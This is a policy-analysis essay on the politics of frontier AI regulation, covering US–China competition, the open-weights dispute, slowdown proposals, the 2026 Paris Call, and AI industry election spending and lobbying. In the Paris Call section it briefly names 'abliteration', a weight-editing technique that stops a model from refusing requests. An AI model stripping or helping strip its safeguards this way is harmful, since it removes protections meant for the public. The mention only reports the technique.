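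This is the best argument for making an American rule depend on China, but it assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. *America First*, by mtslive, calls the United States the only country that can produce a frontier model and argues that slowing American labs would probably slow open models abroad too. This could happen through distillation, for example, because Chinese developers would have less advanced American outputs to train on. If Chinese labs lost half as much time as American ones, the six-month lead would last four years instead of two. The United States might then be able to adopt a temporary speed limit without losing its lead, even if China did not adopt one.

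When reporters asked Trump in September whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", The Times of Israel reported. On that view, a level field has little point, because the aim is to stay ahead.

Anthropic also openly wants to stay ahead of China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse service to companies anywhere whose majority owners are based in restricted regions such as China. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up.

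This may well be right as security policy, but it is not a complaint about unfair competition. It also complicates the request for shared limits. In November, Amodei wanted the United States to seek safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". A Chinese developer could reply that holding both countries to the same pace would keep China behind. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei's comparison with Cold War treaties, which capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent. But both sides of those treaties had roughly comparable arsenals, and a country that is behind and can't buy the best chips has less reason to accept a cap.

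Still, at least one person in the Chinese industry appears to support common rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that would apply to all developers of advanced AI, and its *Individual Signatories* includes Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, among the first names listed. Tang signed in a personal capacity, which does not commit Z.ai. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have no known position on an international slowdown. The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to cooperate. Amodei praised the White House for steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

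### The dispute over open weights

When Chinese competitors publish their models' weights, a rule is harder to apply to them, even inside the United States. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Amodei argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse.

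OpenAI's position was softer. It has published its own open model, and a spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". The company warned about distillation and asked for a national framework under which the government could evaluate new models quickly. It did not explain how that framework would treat open weights.

Officials in the Trump administration were more confrontational. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones. But as Axios pointed out, the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. Until it had some, equal treatment would have required very little of anyone.

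Supporters of open models answered that the loss of control is an advantage, because no single company can decide who uses a model or how. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since researchers can study and modify open models more freely. Other advocates feared that rules against distillation could restrict models whose developers had copied nothing. In early August, large American technology companies asked Washington for a free and competitive AI market (Bolt, 2026, *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC*). They argued that such a market would help to counter China, a goal that supporters of the opposite policy also cited.

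David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suggested that the scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious interest here, because they sell access to closed models and lose some customers to free ones. The two companies agreed less about their own duties. In the weeks before the Axios report, Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision. None of this shows that Amodei is wrong about published weights, since a developer can't recall them.

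How much a market-wide rule could achieve depends on its purpose. Suppose a Chinese lab's open model has 1,000 business customers in the United States. American cloud companies rent it to 700 of them, the lab itself sells access to 100, and the other 200 run downloaded copies on their own servers. A law that put duties on cloud companies as well as developers could cover the model for the first 700 customers. If the lab obeyed, the law would also cover its 100 direct customers, and OpenAI would compete on similar terms for 80 percent of the total. This would do much to level the market, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July put no such duties on cloud companies that host a model unchanged.

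The same law would do much less to prevent a biological attack, because one malicious person with a downloaded copy could be enough. That person could also remove the model's safeguards, and no American regulator could reliably find every copy. To reduce this danger, somebody has to test the model before its developer publishes it, but the developer may be in a country that doesn't require the test. The demand for worldwide coverage is therefore sound for tests of the most dangerous capabilities, but much weaker for transparency reports or consumer protection, where national rules on sellers and hosts can achieve most of the aim.

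### Calls for a slowdown

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 assumed a worldwide scope. Its signatories asked for help developing the "technical and governance tools" to slow down, but did not say when anyone should use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the number of signatories on July 29, and SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* later reported more than 1,300.

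The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists naivety about China among the first criticisms. A post on the AI Impacts blog takes nearly the opposite view, asking why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei couldn't simply agree to pause together and bring in China's leader. Verification is part of the difficulty. Anthropic's June report said each lab would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai fairly describes the report's proposal as a conditional and collective pause.

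Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was less absolute about needing every developer to take part. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that companies didn't have to take his three steps in order. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever its rivals did, though it also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Two leading developers thus accepted a fairly intrusive measure that many competitors remained free to refuse.

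Amodei's second step, an agreement on limits among companies in democratic countries, is harder. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Karpf raises a political objection, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police and regulate itself at all. If the largest companies negotiated the limits among themselves, they could choose ones that favored them over smaller competitors.

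Amodei described three levels of difficulty for agreements with China and other authoritarian countries. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. But American companies have the strongest reason to insist on Chinese participation in the speed limit. They would lose almost no sales from a ban on helping people make biological weapons, so the United States could adopt one alone and keep negotiating.

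A complete pause has the most demanding condition. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In December, he said he would support a pause only if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). Support on those terms commits Anthropic to little while no such agreement is in sight, much as ExxonMobil could safely support a carbon tax it never expected to pay. But the condition is more reasonable for a pause than for any other measure, since a pause gives an uncovered rival the most time to catch up. Anthropic has also accepted evaluators without a similar condition, which makes its position harder to dismiss as an excuse.

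### The Paris Call

Governments and AI companies signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on November 9, 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. It describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global". This is true of pandemics and large cyberattacks, but much less true of the harms that consumer rules address.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither list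 includes xAI or any Chinese developer.

Developers that signed the text promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak.

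Its passage on open weights is a compromise. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including through "abliteration", a technique that edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. They also recognize the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish weights, and Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models, could therefore sign the same text as Anthropic. But the text doesn't specify what any of them should do before publishing a dangerous model, which was the main point of the July dispute.

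The Paris Call is wider than any national law in the countries it names, but it covers fewer of OpenAI's competitors than SB 53 does because it binds only those who sign. Fifteen months after warning California about Chinese companies, OpenAI signed a declaration that none of them had joined. The most likely reason is that the declaration required little that OpenAI wasn't already doing, so the company expected to lose hardly any business to competitors that hadn't signed. If so, OpenAI's willingness to accept a rule depended at least as much on what the rule would cost it as on how many rivals the rule covered.

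It is not known why Google and Meta stayed out, and some of their employees had signed the July letter. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), so either company could still join.

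## Do spending and lobbying match the public positions?

Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call, but both paid to influence California's legislative elections in the same season. Spending counts as step five on the scale of support only when it goes toward passing a binding duty, and most of the known AI money in American politics in 2025 and 2026 went toward electing candidates.

AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they disclose their donors and don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest networks also have nonprofit arms, which don't have to name their donors.

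### Two national networks

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. That year it and its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The group is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections and backed friendly candidates in both parties. Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins.

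Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future, and it wants stronger safeguards. But both groups would accept a federal rule in place of state ones, and they differ over how strong that rule must be. Brad Carson, who runs the nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said preemption would be acceptable alongside a "comprehensive federal approach", according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that his group opposed state laws as such.

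The biggest fight between the Leading the Future and Public First networks was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against him, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Citation Needed's *Public First* puts the Public First network's spending in his favor at $13.2 million, while Stan's figure is about $15 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

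Leading the Future supports the RAISE Act in its final form. According to CNBC, it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher version, before Governor Hochul got lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and penalties. A group worried only about a patchwork of state laws would have had reason to oppose both versions. Leading the Future objected to how strict Bores's version was, and strictness was probably also a large part of OpenAI's objection to SB 1047.

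| Candidate for Congress | Connection to AI law | Known support or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Co-wrote New York's RAISE Act | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against; Public First: $13.2 million for |
| Scott Wiener | Wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | Public First: $3 million in October to a super PAC backing him, after earlier gifts |
| Jay Obernolte | Led the federal June draft and the FRONTIER Act | Leading the Future: $260,000 for, by late May |
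| Suhas Subramanyam | Sponsor of the FRONTIER Act | Leading the Future announced its support in April |
| Nathaniel Moran | Co-sponsor of the federal AI Kill Switch Act | Leading the Future: $200,000 for |

The figures for Wiener and Moran come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Those for Obernolte and Subramanyam come from an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

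Leading the Future's spending is limited evidence that it punishes legislators who write state laws and rewards those who write federal ones. The evidence for punishment comes from a single race, because almost all of the network's opposition spending was against Bores. Wiener wrote a much stricter bill than Bores did, and the network spent next to nothing against him. Its support for federal legislators is also ambiguous. Obernolte got his money about ten days before he released a draft that would have overridden state laws, which suits the network's aims. Moran's bill suits those aims much less well, and Hashim and Irwin treat the network's gift to him as a sign that the group had strayed from its original mission.

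Some of this money probably bought goodwill rather than a policy. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In Oklahoma's Senate race, both networks supported Republican Kevin Hern. Leading the Future's network spent $221,000 and Public First's spent $808,000.

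### Whose money was it?

| Donor | Type of donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors | $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | OpenAI's president and his wife | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity | AI company | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| Meta | Frontier developer | $65 million, with $25 million later returned | Its own committees for state races |
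| Anthropic | Frontier developer | $40 million | Public First Action |
| Dario Amodei and five other Anthropic employees | Executive and staff | $3.2 million | Public First's lead super PAC |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Staff | Over $215,000 | Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future |

Andreessen and Horowitz gave in August 2025 and February 2026, the Brockmans in September 2025, and the Anthropic employees in May and June 2026. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) describes the last gifts in the table, which came partly from researchers who study AI's risks.

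Summaries often combine money from companies with money from individuals. Citation Needed's page on Leading the Future credits an AI company with $25 million, the exact amount the Brockmans gave. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combines the two for a total of more than $180 million. That total is a fair measure of the industry's influence, but it can't show whether a particular company's spending matched its public positions.

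In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), published on June 1, OpenAI wrote that the company itself had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that "no outside political group" represented its views. OpenAI was less separate from such groups than this statement suggests. Its employee Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. A month before the statement, the director of Build American AI told Transformer that OpenAI was one of the group's four funders, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had funded either group.

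The denial about money is plausible, since no disclosed gift contradicts it and the director may have been thinking of Brockman. But the network's $10 million campaign for preemption closely matched what OpenAI was asking of the White House in 2025. Their positions matched again in 2026, when OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 and Build American AI soon did the same. OpenAI staff objected to the connection. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told them in June that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had announced a second $25 million from the couple.

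Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million of its own money to Public First Action, and listed the policies it hoped the group would promote, including a robust federal framework, transparency duties, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). It added another $20 million in July and said that neither gift could be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026).

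That restriction matters less than it appears to, because Anthropic's gift can pay for public education and leave more of the other donors' money for elections. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, as Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so about $60 million had come from donors other than Anthropic. The group had already sent several million dollars to its super PACs by April.

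Anthropic's spending comes closest to step five of any in the table, because it paid for advocacy of duties that would bind Anthropic itself, though not for a campaign for one named bill. The company's private lobbying was in tension with its donations. Critics thought the safeguards in its draft bill were too weak to justify overriding state rules, and Public First Action was supposed to resist that kind of preemption. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Anthropic's promise to narrow the preemption clause brought the draft closer to the position it was paying to promote.

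### Meta and Google in the states

Meta directed its political spending at state governments. It launched the American Technology Excellence Project in September 2025 to resist what it considered poorly written state bills on AI and technology, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes four committees, including one for Republicans that began in Texas and one for Democrats that began in Illinois. The committees had spent only about $1.9 million by June 2026, and Anastasakos's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) reported in October that Meta had taken $25 million back.

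Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of all contributions to outside groups active in California's legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

This spending fits the companies' requests for preemption, because both the spending and preemption reduce the number of state rules. It isn't evidence that either company wanted a federal duty to replace those rules, since state legislators can't vote for one. Meta may also have cared more about other issues. It was building three data centers in Texas, where The Texas Tribune (2026) reported disputes over whether to regulate data centers because of their water use.

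Microsoft and xAI have no known committee of this kind. Neither do Mistral or the main Chinese developers, but US law bars foreign companies from spending on American elections, so we can't infer their views from the lack of a committee.

### What lobbying records leave out

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must file reports every quarter. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, and Meta about $24 million. Each report gives a single total for the quarter and lists the subjects lobbied on, usually with bill numbers, but it doesn't divide the money among the subjects or show the company's position on them. If one company lobbied for the FRONTIER Act's audits and another against them, both reports would list H.R. 9925.

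The EU's transparency register has the same weakness. Companies declare roughly how much they spend each year and which EU laws interest them, but not what they want changed. By 2025, Meta was declaring about €10 million a year for lobbying on all subjects.

The most revealing records of private lobbying, on OpenAI's 2022 requests to the EU and Anthropic's draft bill, became public only through a freedom of information request and a leak. Lobbying filings can still help check a claim of neutrality. If a company says it takes no interest in a bill that appears in its filings, the discrepancy needs explaining.

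### When an association opposes what its member supports

TechNet, an association that counted Anthropic as a member in 2024, campaigned against SB 53. According to the Future of Life Institute, TechNet argued that the bill was too broad and that its disclosure and reporting duties could expose trade secrets or magnify security weaknesses. If Anthropic was still paying dues in 2025, it helped fund lobbying against a bill it publicly supported.

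Anthropic may still have been sincere. An association lobbies on dozens of subjects, and a member may stay for its work on taxes or immigration despite failing to change its position on AI. Anthropic made its disagreement obvious, but Google's case is harder to interpret because it has no known position of its own on SB 53. TechNet may have expressed a view that Google held but preferred not to state, or Google may have disagreed and kept quiet. Associations could settle this by publishing how members voted on each position, but they rarely do.

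Investors, too, can end up backing groups on opposite sides of the same law. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders supply most of Leading the Future's disclosed money, also backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed SB 315 and the RAISE Act, the two laws that Leading the Future and its nonprofit arm came to endorse.

### Do universal rules serve the largest companies?

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a rush of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture here means a company shaping a rule to protect its own position, for example by raising its rivals' costs. On this view, a large developer should want a universal rule.

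Anthropic replies that the rules it supports exempt small companies. When it announced its February donation, it wrote that transparency duties should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, and that good governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. SB 53 already limits its heavier duties to developers with revenue above $500 million.

This answers the charge about start-ups fairly well, but it doesn't protect developers that are about to cross the threshold, and they are the ones most likely to challenge the leaders. If the heavier duties cost $10 million a year, a developer that grows from $490 million in revenue to $510 million must spend half of the added revenue on compliance. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same duties cost 0.05% of revenue.

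Companies that publish their models have a different complaint, which revenue thresholds don't address. If a duty to withdraw dangerous models leads a large developer to stop publishing weights, start-ups that built products on them lose a free supplier, even though the law exempts those start-ups. When Yann LeCun made the accusation of regulatory capture in 2023, his employer, Meta, was a leading publisher of open models and had its own interest in the outcome.

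The donations don't divide neatly by company size, as they would if the simplest version of the charge were true. Anthropic paid to promote regulation, but Meta, which is far larger, paid to resist it in the states, and OpenAI's president gave $25 million to a network that wanted less regulation. The Campaign Legal Center worries about nearly the opposite kind of capture, in which an industry uses elections to escape regulation. This fits Leading the Future's 2025 campaign better than it fits anything Public First has done.

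Internal documents would help the critics most, as they did with Philip Morris. Lobbying to lower a revenue threshold, or asking for tests that only its own contractors could perform, would also count against a developer. The reply to the critics would be stronger if a developer backed strong enforcement against itself, or kept supporting a bill after amendments exempted more of its competitors. Anthropic's approval of SB 53's exemptions is modest evidence of this kind. The law's effect on the market is still unknown because it has been in force only since January 2026, too short a time to tell whether developers near the $500 million revenue threshold are falling behind.
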